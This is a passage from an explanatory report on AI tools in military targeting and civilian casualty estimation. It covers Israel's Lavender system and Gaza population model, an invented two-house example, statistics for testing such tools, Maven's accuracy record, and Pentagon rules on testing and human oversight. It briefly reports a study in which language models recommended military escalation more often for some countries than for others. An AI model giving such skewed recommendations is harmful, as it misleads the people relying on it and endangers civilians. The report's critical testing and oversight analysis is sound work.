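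About two weeks into the war, according to these officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's results by hand and found that 90 per cent had a link to Hamas. After that, nobody had to examine why the software had picked someone. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The 90 per cent figure probably didn't hold for all 37,000, because a lower threshold brings in people who resemble known members less closely. Even if it did, about 3,700 of them had no such link. The check also measured affiliation with Hamas, which isn't the same as being a fighter. One source said that the training data had included civil defence workers.

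How Lavender works is partly conjecture. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) interprets it as a classifier that looks for attributes its designers chose, so its results can be no better than those choices. Human Rights Watch (2024) inferred from an Israeli officer's presentation that the software itself determines which attributes matter. On either interpretation, the score measures resemblance to known members. When a civilian man is wrongly marked as a member, he is left out of the civilian count, and his family may die in a strike that has no military target.

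The officers also worked with preset casualty limits. An order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, according to *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt, and the limit had rarely reached 10. A second order limited the total at risk to 500 civilians a day, but the military removed that limit two days later. From 5 November, a strike that put more than 10 civilians at risk required special approval if the target was a junior militant who was not an immediate danger to Israeli troops. +972's sources remembered limits of 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant, with a drop to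 five for a time, and more than 100 for a few senior commanders.

Officers needed to estimate how many civilians were at risk to decide whether a strike was within the limit. Kingsley reports that they sometimes hacked a target's phone to listen to who was nearby, or traced the phones of the building's other residents, which could take more than an hour. They lacked the time to do this for most low-ranking targets. Seventeen soldiers and officials described a quicker method. The military had divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most the size of a few city blocks. It compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each sector with pre-war levels to estimate what share of the residents remained, and officers then assumed that every building in the sector had emptied at the same rate.

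+972's sources described much the same calculation in a part of the article that Green Social Thought republished. Software used a building's size and a list of its residents to estimate how many people lived there before the war, then reduced that number by the share of the neighbourhood that had left. If half had left, a house estimated to hold 10 people was counted as holding five, and some results were not whole numbers. To save time, nobody watched the house to check who was inside.

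The pre-war figures may also have been poor. Human Rights Watch found data for all 620 blocks in the source code of an Israeli military website, apparently published by mistake. The population figures matched a ten-year-old census, but Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the military used the data for.

This population model multiplied one number by another, which is hardly AI, and a rule that covers only AI might not apply to it. The model is still relevant because a far more advanced tool would make the same mistake if it produced an estimate for a district and applied it to a house.

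Several of the model's faults make the estimate too low. A phone with no power looks the same in the data as one whose owner has left, and Gaza had long power cuts. People in danger also gather in large groups, so a building may hold more people than the model expects. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* adds that young children and some elderly or disabled people may not carry phones. The model compared phone use with pre-war levels, when those people had no phones either, so this would distort the result only if they stayed behind while the phone owners left. That is plausible for people who cannot walk far.

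The estimate could also be hours old. Kingsley describes a strike aimed at a money changer seven hours after officers had last checked where he was. He had already left, and the strike killed two women.

On 16 November 2023, an Israeli strike aimed at a tunnel hit the Malaka family's house on the edge of Gaza City. Sixteen people had lived there before the war. Two surviving brothers said that 52 were inside that day, because relatives had moved in, and that at least 42 died. The newspaper inferred that the formula would have suggested only a handful of people, because the neighbourhood was largely empty by then. If four-fifths of the district had left, for example, the formula would have given 3.2, a fifth of 16. The military's estimate is not public. Phone reception had failed across Gaza some hours earlier, so even the slower method of tracing residents' phones might have found nobody.

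From November, American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model. Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use drones more to look for civilians, but little or nothing happened for at least several weeks.

### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military disputes much of this. It calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and denied to +972 Magazine that it keeps a list of people to kill. It says that these tools are auxiliary, that an analyst must independently verify that each target is legitimate, and that officers assess the expected harm and military advantage of each attack individually. It also says the Gospel, its system for finding buildings and equipment to target, has helped reduce civilian casualties. Critics in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) call that claim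 unproven at best.

In its statement to the New York Times, the military acknowledged changing its rules of engagement after 7 October. It described the conflict as unprecedented, pointed to Hamas fighters hiding among civilians and in tunnels, and said its methods "adhere to the rules of law". The statement did not address questions about the population model.

The two accounts of Lavender could both be accurate. At least eight officers told the Times that the amount of checking varied from unit to unit. Some units confirmed that a man was a militant only after hearing him talk about his role, and three officers said that other units accepted anyone listed in Lavender. The military may well have required an independent check that some units skipped. A written rule is therefore poor evidence that checks took place, and a reviewer would learn much more from a log of them.

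The evidence about the population model is stronger. Two investigations obtained matching descriptions of it, one from 17 people, and the military has not publicly rebutted them. Just Security suggests the military might argue that better intelligence was not feasible in the first days and that a rough figure was better than none. That argument is reasonable for an urgent strike, but much less convincing for a general practice that lasted weeks in a territory about 25 miles long and under drone surveillance day and night.

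### The two houses with an evacuation rate

Suppose fighting has reached the town in the invented example. House A and House B are in a district of 20 similar houses. Before the war, each house held eight people at night, or 160 in all. Phone data shows that three-quarters of these people have left, so the software estimates that two people remain in every house, including A and B.

That district figure is exactly right, since 40 people remain. But 24 of them have moved into House A, which has a cellar. The other 16 are in houses further away, and House B is empty.

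| At night | Evacuation-rate estimate | Actual position |
|---|---|---|
| People in the district | 40 | 40 |
| People in House A | 2 | 24 |
| People in House B | 2 | 0 |
| Casualties in House A | 1.5 | 18 |
| Casualties in House B | 0.25 | 0 |
| Casualty estimate | 1.75, rounded up to 2 | 18 |

Before anyone applied the evacuation rate, the night estimate was 7, above the cut-off value of 5, so the analyst had to restrict the attack to daytime. The new estimate of 2 removes that restriction. The software has therefore led to a night attack being allowed when the correct night estimate is 18 and the decision should go to the Secretary of Defense.

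The district total is correct, so testing it would not reveal the problem. A developer could truthfully report that the tool's population figures were 100 per cent accurate. The test has to compare the tool's number for each house with the number of people actually there, and include some crowded houses. In a strike file, the problem shows up as identical figures for House A and House B when nobody has looked at either.

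Power cuts make the estimate worse. If half of the remaining residents cannot charge their phones, the software calculates that seven-eighths of the district's residents have left and assigns one person to each house. The casualty estimate falls to 1 even though nobody has moved. A sudden drop in the estimate on the day of a blackout should make a reviewer suspicious.

The limit matters as much as the estimate in determining who can approve a strike. Under a limit of 5, the correct figure of 18 would have required approval at the top level, but under a limit of 20, a mid-ranking officer could have approved the strike even with a perfect estimate.

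### The case for using AI

AI could also catch errors like these. The most persuasive proposals come from Lewis and Ilachinski, who started with how civilians had died and then looked for narrow tasks that software might do. In most of the incidents they reviewed, forces did not anticipate any civilian harm when they decided to attack. Often the civilians were indoors and unseen, or arrived after the estimate was made.

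The first proposal is an alert when someone enters the area around a target. Drone operators often zoom in just before a strike, which makes it easier to miss a person walking into the edge of the scene. Forces in Afghanistan learned to switch to a wider view before deciding. Software could monitor the wider area while the operator concentrates on the target.

A second alert would compare the images behind the estimate with newer ones taken for the strike itself. It might flag extra vehicles beside a building, which a busy analyst could overlook. The study found no standard process or tool for checking whether anything had changed since the estimate. In the example, two unfamiliar cars and a pile of mattresses outside House A would be enough to prompt another look, even if the software had not detected the 24 people inside.

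The other two proposals are to warn that the vehicle being tracked may no longer be the original one, and to recognise protected symbols such as a red cross or red crescent. Infrared cameras make coloured symbols hard to distinguish, so people sometimes miss them.

All four tools would add a reason for caution to a process that otherwise stays the same. A false alarm takes some time, and a missed warning leaves the estimate no worse than before. This is a great advantage over software that supplies the occupancy figure, because an undercount there can directly cause an attack. But operators may start to ignore an alert that sounds for every passing car, and they may treat silence as proof that nobody is there. A comparison of images would show nothing if 24 people had walked to House A at night with what they could carry.

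Statistics can be more accurate than traditional intelligence, which is an argument for even the kind of estimates used in Gaza. A Just Security article describes how Allied mathematicians in the Second World War used serial numbers from captured German tanks to estimate production at 246 a month. Spies had put it at 1,400, and German records later showed 245. But the mathematicians were estimating a total, which samples are good for, while an officer planning a strike needs to know how many people are in one house. The article suggests using drones and ground intelligence to check the statistical estimate before a strike, and correcting the formula afterwards.

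### What evidence exists that the tools work

Most of the public evidence is about speed. In a series of American exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of one that had needed more than 2,000 in Iraq in 2003, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. The labour saved could protect civilians if some of it went into checking houses, but the exercises do not establish that it did, or that the team's estimates of civilian harm were accurate. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* (2024), published by the London defence institute RUSI, concluded that Israel had used its AI tools more for speed than accuracy.

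There is a little evidence for the protective tools. Lewis and Ilachinski mention field experiments in which the Australian armed forces showed that software recognising protected symbols was useful, but they give no error rates. The rest of their case is a reasoned argument, in which they matched 26 ways of protecting civilians with 33 kinds of AI application and judged which pairs were promising. They also found in 2022 that militaries were not seeking equipment for its value in reducing civilian harm, which may partly explain why there was so little to measure.

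*Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) presents a set of categories and logical rules for judging the side effects of attacking an enemy's AI system. It does not test AI as a means of counting civilians, so it does not validate AI estimates. Its one demonstration is an invented cyberattack on a military system that shares computers with civilian emergency services. The scenario sets the probability of civilian harm at 0.81 and its severity at "severe". Because the probability is above the model's threshold of 0.75, a rule calls for mitigation, such as delaying the attack until someone can disconnect the civilian services.

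The demonstration shows that the rules give the intended answer and that a reviewer can trace which values produced it, which would be useful in any estimate. But the figure of 0.81 was an assumption, and the paper doesn't compare it or the threshold with a real attack. Citing the model in support of an occupancy tool therefore provides no evidence of how many people are in House A.

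## Testing an AI tool before and after it is fielded

To learn how often a tool miscounts the people in houses like House A, testers must run it on houses whose occupants someone has already counted. Until June 2026, the White House required tests of AI that supplied casualty estimates, and the Pentagon's principles and test policies still call for them. None of these documents sets a public pass mark, so a reviewer has to judge whether a test was good enough, which takes a little arithmetic.

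### What the 2024 condition asked for

The White House made rigorous testing a condition of using AI in casualty estimates but did not define "rigorous". At the least, a rigorous test is one that the tool could have failed. It has a pass mark written down beforehand, enough cases the developer has not seen to reveal a fairly rare error, and a report that includes the failures. A demonstration on video footage chosen by the supplier does not meet this standard, however well the tool performs. "Assurance" adds a written argument that connects the test results to how staff will use the tool.

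A "well-defined use" has to be narrow enough that someone can tell whether a particular strike falls outside it. "Counting people in drone video" is too broad. "Estimating how many people are inside detached houses in this province, from at least an hour of video, for the casualty analysis" is about right. Evidence of meeting the condition would be a statement like this, dated before the test, and a strike file that matches it. If an analyst used the tool on an apartment block, excellent results on detached houses would not satisfy the condition.

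The condition also covered the tool's whole life, so it required records from after the tool entered service. These would include results for each version staff used, checks on performance in the field, and a decision about what would make the unit stop using the tool. A certificate from 2024 would not cover a strike in early 2026 if the supplier had updated the model in between.

### The minimum practices as a checklist

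The framework also set minimum practices for high-impact AI, which probably included casualty estimation tools. These practices lapsed with the rest of the framework, but they still make a good checklist because they divide "testing" into items a reviewer can ask to see.

| Practice | What the White House required | What to look for with an occupancy tool |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Purpose, expected benefit, possible failures, and evidence that AI suits the task better than the alternatives | A comparison with the regional table on the same houses |
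| Data quality | Where the data came from, whether they cover the range of real inputs, and how the agency will measure and limit errors | How much of the training video shows this region, at night, with crowded homes |
| Realistic test | Enough testing in a realistic context to confirm that the tool works | Occupied family homes, including some with unusual numbers of people |
| Independent evaluation | An evaluation of the planned use by people not directly involved in development, where practicable | The evaluator's name and employer, and who held the test data |
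| Monitoring | Regular tests during use, with the results available to operators | Dated error rates for each version |

Under the impact assessment, an agency was not supposed to use the AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks. For House A, the alternative is the regional table, so a tool with a fairly high error rate could still be worth using if it was more accurate than the table.

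The requirement for independent evaluation was weaker. An agency could skip the evaluation if it had a good reason, and the evaluator could work for the same agency. Agencies that could not see a commercial model's training data had to get an adequate description from the supplier. They also had to check, where applicable, whether performance differed across demographic groups. An obvious check for a tool that counts people is whether it misses children more often than adults.

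NSPM-11 replaced this list with its four general qualities. These include reliability and robustness, which the White House defines as maintaining "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, even outside the intended operating conditions. As written, the robustness requirement goes further than the 2024 condition, which covered only defined uses. A counting tool built for dry villages would have to keep working in snow, but the White House does not specify how well.

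Controllability is more useful to a reviewer. It means being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct the system when necessary. A unit that never finds out how many people were in a house cannot monitor outcomes. Steerability, the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards set objectives, matters more for language models than for a tool that counts people. The memorandum does not require an impact assessment, a realistic setting or an independent evaluator, though the standard test methods it ordered may require them.

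### Finding the right answers to test against

Once the use is clear, the testers need "ground truth", the correct answers against which they will score the tool. These are hard to get for people indoors. The easiest method is to have analysts watch the same video and write down how many people they see, but the analysts cannot see people indoors either, so the test measures only whether the tool agrees with them. If the analysts see two people at House A and the tool reports two, the tool gets full marks even though 16 people are inside.

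The true number of people in each house has to come from a source other than the drone video. Testers can put volunteers in houses on a training range and know exactly how many are inside, but volunteers imitate family life poorly. Testers can also survey households in a friendly town, where the drone films real families, though it is less certain who was at home when it passed. A good test would probably use both methods.

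Labelling is also dull, and people do it badly. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the Pentagon's Project Maven, told The Wire China that military volunteers labelled the project's early images inconsistently and sometimes scrawled expletives on them. She said the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI, requires an independent set of test data that developers never receive. The set must share no examples with the training data and must include conditions unlike those in training. If the test and training data are not kept separate, a model can score well on houses it was in effect trained on.

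Choosing what to score in a test matters as much as the results. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. For a tool used in estimating civilian harm, the operational measure is the error in the final casualty estimate, not the error in the count.

### Missed civilians and false alarms

Suppose a tool labels buildings as occupied or empty, and testers run it on 1,000 buildings, of which 100 are occupied. It detects 95 per cent of the occupied ones and labels 5 per cent of the empty ones as occupied.

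| | Actually occupied | Actually empty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool reports "occupied" | 95 | 45 | 140 |
| Tool reports "empty" | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The tool classifies 950 of the 1,000 buildings correctly, so its accuracy is 95 per cent, but it classifies five occupied buildings as empty. Accuracy is a poor measure here because most of the buildings are empty. A program that reported "empty" every time would be 90 per cent accurate and would miss every occupied building.

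Testers therefore use two other measures. Recall is the share of occupied buildings that the tool finds, here 95 per cent. Precision is the share of its "occupied" reports that are correct, here 95 out of 140, or 68 per cent. Recall matters more for protecting civilians, but a tool can get perfect recall by calling every building occupied, so a reviewer needs both measures.

The average also does not show which buildings the tool missed. The tool might find all 90 ordinary occupied homes but only five of the ten where families shelter in a cellar. Its recall would then be 95 per cent overall but 50 per cent for the homes with cellar shelters. If each ordinary home holds four people and each cellar holds 24, the tool would have missed 120 of 600 people, or a fifth.

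Developers can usually adjust the threshold at which the tool labels a building "occupied". Suppose a more cautious setting finds 99 of the 100 occupied buildings instead of 95, but flags 225 empty ones instead of 45. The four extra detections come with 180 extra false alarms, or 45 per detection. At five minutes each, checking those extra false alarms would take analysts 15 hours.

The value of the cautious setting depends on how much worse the agency considers a missed building than a false alarm. The setting is clearly better if one missed building counts as much as 100 false alarms, but worse if it counts as much as 20. The people responsible for civilian harm should choose this ratio and write it down before the test. Otherwise the supplier will choose it when setting the threshold, probably without telling anyone.

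### How many trials are enough

A supplier may report that its tool found the occupants in all 300 test houses. This is good evidence, but the tool could still miss people in other houses. If its true miss rate were 1 per cent, it would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.99^300) of succeeding in all 300 houses, assuming the tests were independent. So at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the test shows only that the miss rate is no higher than about 1 per cent.

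If a test produces no misses, dividing three by the number of trials gives a rough upper limit on the miss rate. Sixty trials without a miss rule out a rate above roughly 5 per cent, and 3,000 rule out one above roughly 0.1 per cent. A single miss in 300 trials raises the upper limit from about 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. If 1,000 targets were struck in a day, as on the first day of the Iran war, and each had one occupied house beside it, a tool with a miss rate of 1 per cent would miss about ten households that day.

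The calculation works only if the trials are independent. Three hundred frames from 30 houses are closer to 30 trials than to 300, because a roof that hides people in one frame hides them in the next. If the tool misses no one in 30 trials, its true miss rate could still be almost 10 per cent. Only occupied houses count towards the miss rate, so if testers choose 300 houses at random and a tenth are occupied, they again have only 30 relevant trials.

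Tests also need enough trials in each set of conditions. Three building types, by day and night, in clear and bad weather, make 12 combinations. Showing a miss rate below about 1 per cent in every combination would take 300 occupied houses in each, or 3,600 in total, which few test programmes could manage. Using 60 houses in each reduces the total to 720, but could only show a miss rate below about 5 per cent for each combination. That is a reasonable compromise as long as the test report gives the results for each combination as well as the average.

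Even a large grid can miss serious failures. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that standard test designs measure chosen points and assume that performance changes smoothly between them. Machine learning often breaks that assumption because a very small change in the input can produce a sharply different output. Standard designs therefore tend to overestimate how predictable these systems are. The guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, using tests that search for failures. For House A, testers might vary the angle of the sun, the roofing material or the washing on the line until the count is wrong.

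### Calibration and limits of use

Many tools report a probability as well as an answer. A tool is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Of 200 houses that it gives a 2 per cent chance of being occupied, about four should be occupied. If testers find people in 20 of them, the tool is badly overconfident, and an analyst who trusts the 2 per cent will check too few houses. Ranges can also be tested this way. If a tool gives ranges with 90 per cent confidence, the true number should fall inside them about nine times in ten.

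A tool that is well calibrated in peacetime may not stay so during a war, even if its software does not change. Suppose displaced families move into the 1,000 buildings in the earlier example, so that 500 are now occupied. The tool still detects 95 per cent of the occupied buildings and still wrongly flags 5 per cent of the empty ones as occupied. It now misses 25 occupied buildings and reports 500 buildings as empty in all, so one "empty" report in 20 is wrong, compared with one in 172 before. That is reason enough to treat mass displacement as a limit of use.

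Such limits are fairly easy to state for ordinary equipment. An aircraft has permitted speeds and altitudes, and engineers know from physics where its behaviour will change abruptly. The Pentagon's guidebook warns that machine learning usually has no comparable theory, and that failures may be scattered among the conditions in which a tool mostly works well. The safest limits are therefore the tested conditions. If the tests covered only detached houses in the dry season, the approval should state that, and the software should ideally warn an analyst who selects anything else.

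### Retesting, and what happened to Maven

Project Maven's image-recognition software is the best public example of why an AI tool has to be retested in each new place it is used. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) describes its first trial on live drone video. The team had trained the software on thousands of hours of older footage, but the new location had more scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals. A few days into the trial, the software identified people, cars and types of building correctly about 60 per cent of the time. After six updates in about eight days, the figure was around 80 per cent.

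*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, describes the early deployments less favorably. Special operations troops in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. It later became more helpful, and once detected someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed, but its detections were still wrong more than half the time. The two accounts may rely on different measures, since a tool can find most of the objects in a scene and still raise many false alarms.

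The most often quoted figures are for tanks and come from a Bloomberg feature of February 2024, which compared Maven with soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. As the Kyiv Independent summarised them, soldiers using various types of imagery correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, falling to 30 per cent in snow. Wilbanks and Chappell attribute these results to early testing of the Maven Smart System, but the results are for the image-recognition models. CSIS treats these models as a separate part of the programme that feeds the Smart System.

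These summaries leave out the number of images and the false alarm rate. If the test had used only 50 images, a score of 60 per cent would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 45 to 75 per cent. The figures should be cited as history, not as evidence of how well any tool counts people in houses.

In 2026 Manson gave further figures on past accuracy. In the Philippines, where the background was mostly green, accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower. In Ukraine it fell to between 10 and 30 per cent, and the software could not tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off. Manson explained in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that scores recovered after the military collected new images and companies retrained the models, sometimes overnight. She said that accuracy on Chinese ships was still "not where anyone would want it to be". There seems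 to be no newer public accuracy figure for Maven, and none for counting civilians indoors.

For an occupancy tool, the size of these drops matters more than the scores. A model that works well in one region may be close to useless in another, and its users may learn this only after they have relied on it. A pass mark set for one setting may also be wrong for another. Manson reports that people expect the military to accept more errors at sea, where few civilians are likely to be present, than in a city.

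Each update needs a new test too, because retraining that improves night-time counts may make daytime counts worse. With six updates in eight days, testers would have time to repeat a 720-house test only if it ran automatically on stored video. Developers who keep seeing the scores may also gradually learn how to do well on the test, so testers have to add new cases. The Department of Defense expects the independent test set to grow over time. It also requires programme managers to decide in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding, and testers to make it possible to promptly detect "data drift", when the inputs in the field stop resembling the data the model learned from.

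Small checks during use can help with this. If staff visit 50 occupied houses a month and the tool has found people in all of them, its true miss rate could still be almost 6 per cent. Fifty checks are therefore too few to confirm a miss rate of 1 per cent, but staff would notice a collapse like the one in the Philippines within the first ten.

### Pentagon guidance and the people who check it

The operational test manual took effect on 9 December 2024. It rests on the Pentagon's own directives, so it remained in effect when the White House rescinded the framework. The manual also suits estimation tools better than Directive 3000.09 does, because it defines an AI-enabled system as any software or other tool that uses AI, whether or not it is a weapon. But the manual applies mainly to systems the Pentagon acquires through its formal processes, so a program a headquarters wrote for itself might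 not be covered.

The February 2025 guidebook gives non-binding advice to government test teams. It covers testing during development, while the manual covers testing under realistic operational conditions. Both recommend "model cards" and "data cards", short documents that describe what a model is for, its known weaknesses and where its data came from. A reviewer with little time should ask for these first. The Department of Defense (2025) published a companion guidebook on autonomous systems that September. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the department planned as of March 2026 to revise its weapon-testing policies by the end of the year, so newer editions may appear soon.

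The department has meanwhile cut the office that oversees operational tests. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number later rose to 45. The office lost its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, but a new cyber unit grew faster than most of the other units.

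GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some of that drop was harmless, because programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled. But staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, sometimes in fields they did not know, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. GAO did not identify any case of this.

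Hegseth's reason was speed. His order, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, described some of the office's work as "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions". He later said that the Pentagon meant to accept more risk in buying weapons to reduce risk in operations. That position is coherent if the main danger is that troops go without equipment, but it is less convincing for a tool that estimates civilian harm, because most of the risk from an untested version falls on civilians near the target.

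The oversight list consists of weapon programmes, and it is unconfirmed whether any casualty estimation tool was ever on it. The list includes only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's faster acquisition routes. A reviewer therefore shouldn't assume that the central office looked at a tool. The manual binds the armed services' own operational test agencies, whose reports are a better place to look.

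### Testing a language model for one job

Most of the methods above assume that a tool has one task with a right answer. General-purpose language models can do thousands of tasks, including some that surprised their developers. The Department of Defense describes the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy", and says testers may have to find out which other tasks a model does reliably, as well as how well it does the specified one. The Pentagon's operational test manual excludes generative AI until test procedures mature, so it has no procedures for the kind of AI that the Maven Smart System gained in late 2024.

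Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, proposes to fill the gap with benchmarks for each military use, teams that try to provoke unlawful recommendations, and testing that continues after deployment. He works for Scale AI, which sells testing services, so he has a commercial interest in the proposal, but he offers some evidence for it. A project by his company and CSIS gave several models foreign policy scenarios written by experts. The models recommended escalation more often for the United States and Britain than for China, Russia or India. A general test of knowledge or reasoning would probably not have revealed this difference.

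Callahan would also test whether a model recommends a less harmful option when one exists, such as a smaller munition near a school. Such tests are worthwhile for planning tools, but a model could pass all of them and still be wrong about who lives next to the target. For a tool that estimates casualties, testing one narrow task is easier and probably more useful.

To test how well a model summarises 40 reports about the area around House A, testers could write sets of reports in which exactly one mentions that a displaced family of eight has moved in, then check whether the summary includes it. They would vary the position of that report, the spelling of the family's name and whether a later report contradicts the first. Some sets should mention no family, to catch a model that invents one. Because the same model can give different answers to the same request, testers should run each set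 several times. But running 30 sets ten times each is much closer to 30 independent trials than to 300.

The test results apply only to the tested combination of model, instructions, settings and document type. If a headquarters rewrites the instructions to ask for shorter summaries, the displaced family may be the first detail the tool omits. If the headquarters replaces the model, it should repeat the whole test.

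### Whether testing costs lives

Long tests can also harm civilians by delaying tools that would have protected them. In August 2021, an American drone strike that did not involve Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul. Kraus reports that a member of the Maven team later blamed the deaths on resistance at Google, whose employees had protested against its work on Maven. The team member argued that the ten would have lived if the military had started using AI on its drone video without delay.

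Nobody can test that claim, and Maven's record in unfamiliar places gives some reason to doubt it. A Google engineer who had opposed Maven objected that people always say AI will save lives but don't really specify how. Kraus thinks this objection goes too far, because software can spot civilians whom people overlook, but he thinks it is unclear how automation affects civilian deaths overall.

Invented figures can show when a test before fielding is worth the delay. Suppose analysts check 100 occupied buildings a month and miss ten, and a new tool would miss five. Analysts would then miss 15 more buildings during a three-month test than the tool would have. But suppose the tool fails in the new region as badly as Maven did in snow, and misses 70 in the first month before anyone withdraws it. That is 60 more than the analysts would have missed. With these figures, skipping the test leads to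 fewer missed buildings on average only if the chance of such a failure is below one in five. Maven's results in the Philippines and Ukraine suggest that the chance is higher than that for a model in new terrain, though it might well be lower for a tool with a good record in similar towns.

There are usually options between a full test and none. The 2024 framework encouraged pilots and limited releases, with close monitoring, as the last stage of testing. At this stage, a unit could let an occupancy tool raise an estimate but not lower it. If the tool reported 24 people in House A, the analyst would have to look again, but if it reported none, the figure from the table would stand. This would provide some of the tool's protection early and avoid the most dangerous error, which is wrongly lowering an estimate. Some risk would remain, because an overcount by day could still lead the unit to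 attack at night instead.

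## Oversight by the people responsible for the estimate

The second condition in the White House's 2024 clause on casualty estimates required "oversight by trained personnel" who were responsible for such estimates and who used appropriate judgment and care. A unit that had tested its tool thoroughly could therefore still have broken the rule if an officer with no training in estimates simply accepted the figure of two people in House A.

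This condition ended with the rest of the framework in June 2026. NSPM-11 refers to "maintaining rigorous oversight" (quoted in Small Wars Journal, 2026), but its public text does not specify who must oversee an estimate. The old wording is still the most specific American description of what oversight should involve, so a reviewer can use it as a checklist even where it is no longer binding.

### Who is responsible, and what they learn

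In an American headquarters, "responsible for such estimates" best fits the qualified estimate analyst. The commander answers for the whole strike, so a unit could argue that the commander is responsible for the estimate too. But the White House also asked for trained personnel, and there is no public evidence that commanders have to take the estimate course. The safest reading is that a qualified analyst had to oversee the AI, whoever else approved the strike.

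That analyst may not use the AI directly. For example, once a user of Target Workbench has confirmed a detection of civilians, the detection can be used in a check for collateral concerns, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. By the time a count reaches the estimate analyst, it may look like any other intelligence. Analysts cannot oversee software if they don't know that it produced the figure, so a reviewer should first find out whether anyone told them.

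The word "trained" could mean trained in making estimates or trained in using the tool. A certificate from the five-day course is good evidence of the first but almost no evidence of the second, because the course's lesson on automated tools does not count towards qualification. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026), from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that operators learn a system's limitations as well as its capabilities, and that those involved in lethal operations pass an examination suited to their role. No such examination for estimate analysts appears to be public. A reviewer should ask for a dated record showing that the analyst trained on the version in use. Preferably, that training included cases in which the tool was wrong, because training that shows only a tool's successes probably teaches people to agree with it.

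The Pentagon seems to be giving people AI faster than it trains them to use it. Its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that more than 1.2 million people had used GenAI.mil, the department's platform for advanced AI models, and that more than 30,000 had received training. That is about one trained person for every 40 users. Most of these users presumably write memos rather than casualty estimates, so the ratio is weak evidence about whether analysts are trained.

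Analysts can also lose their skills by relying on AI. After a year of letting software fill in occupancy figures, an analyst may no longer notice an implausible one. Wilbanks and Chappell warn of this and describe the WARP Act, a bill by Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton that would have the Pentagon study how AI affects the people who use it. Without waiting for the study, a unit could have its analysts do one estimate in ten without the tool and compare the results.

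### What a signature attests

No public American rule appears to define what a signature on an AI-assisted estimate certifies. An analyst's signature might mean only that the analyst followed the method, or also that the analyst checked the inputs. A commander's signature shows that a person with the right authority accepted the estimate and ordered the strike, but not that the commander knew software had counted the people in House A.

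The wording above the signature therefore matters. Someone who signs under "approved" has stated nothing about the evidence. If the wording is instead "I compared the number of people in each house with a source that the tool did not use", and the signer names the source, an investigator can later check the statement.

"Appropriate judgment and care" is harder to verify because nobody has defined "appropriate". The anthropologist Roberto González, quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of*, called similar wording in a Senate bill a loophole that would probably make it meaningless. American diplomats have defended flexibility. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that in this year's UN talks on autonomous weapons, they again declined to accept fixed thresholds for human judgment that could constrain operations.

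There is a decent case for flexibility in estimates too, since a radar station in an empty desert needs less checking than a storehouse beside two homes. But a unit can still write down, before the strike, how much checking it considers appropriate for each kind of target. If it decides only after something has gone wrong, whatever it did will tend to look appropriate.

### From the source data to a referral

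The White House did not break oversight into steps. The order of steps below suits the errors AI tools tend to make and puts the tool's answer as late as possible.

The analyst should start with the source data, checking the date and hour it was collected and whether anything relevant has happened since, such as an evacuation order. If the tool counted people in House A from video shot at two in the morning, its figure has no bearing on a daytime attack on a weekday, even if the count was accurate. The analyst should also write down a rough estimate of their own before looking at the tool's figure, because it is much harder to form an independent view afterward.

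Next, the analyst needs to know how uncertain the tool's estimate is, because a "2" alone doesn't show how wrong it might be. The analyst also needs to know whether the testers covered houses like this one.

The independent check is probably the most valuable step, and the easiest to fake. Suppose the tool misses the people in one of every 20 occupied houses, and an analyst using different evidence does too. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss the people in only one occupied house in 400. But if the analyst watches the same drone video as the tool, a roof that hides a family from the software also hides them from the analyst, and the combined miss rate could stay close to one in 20. A second AI model that uses the same video has the same weakness.

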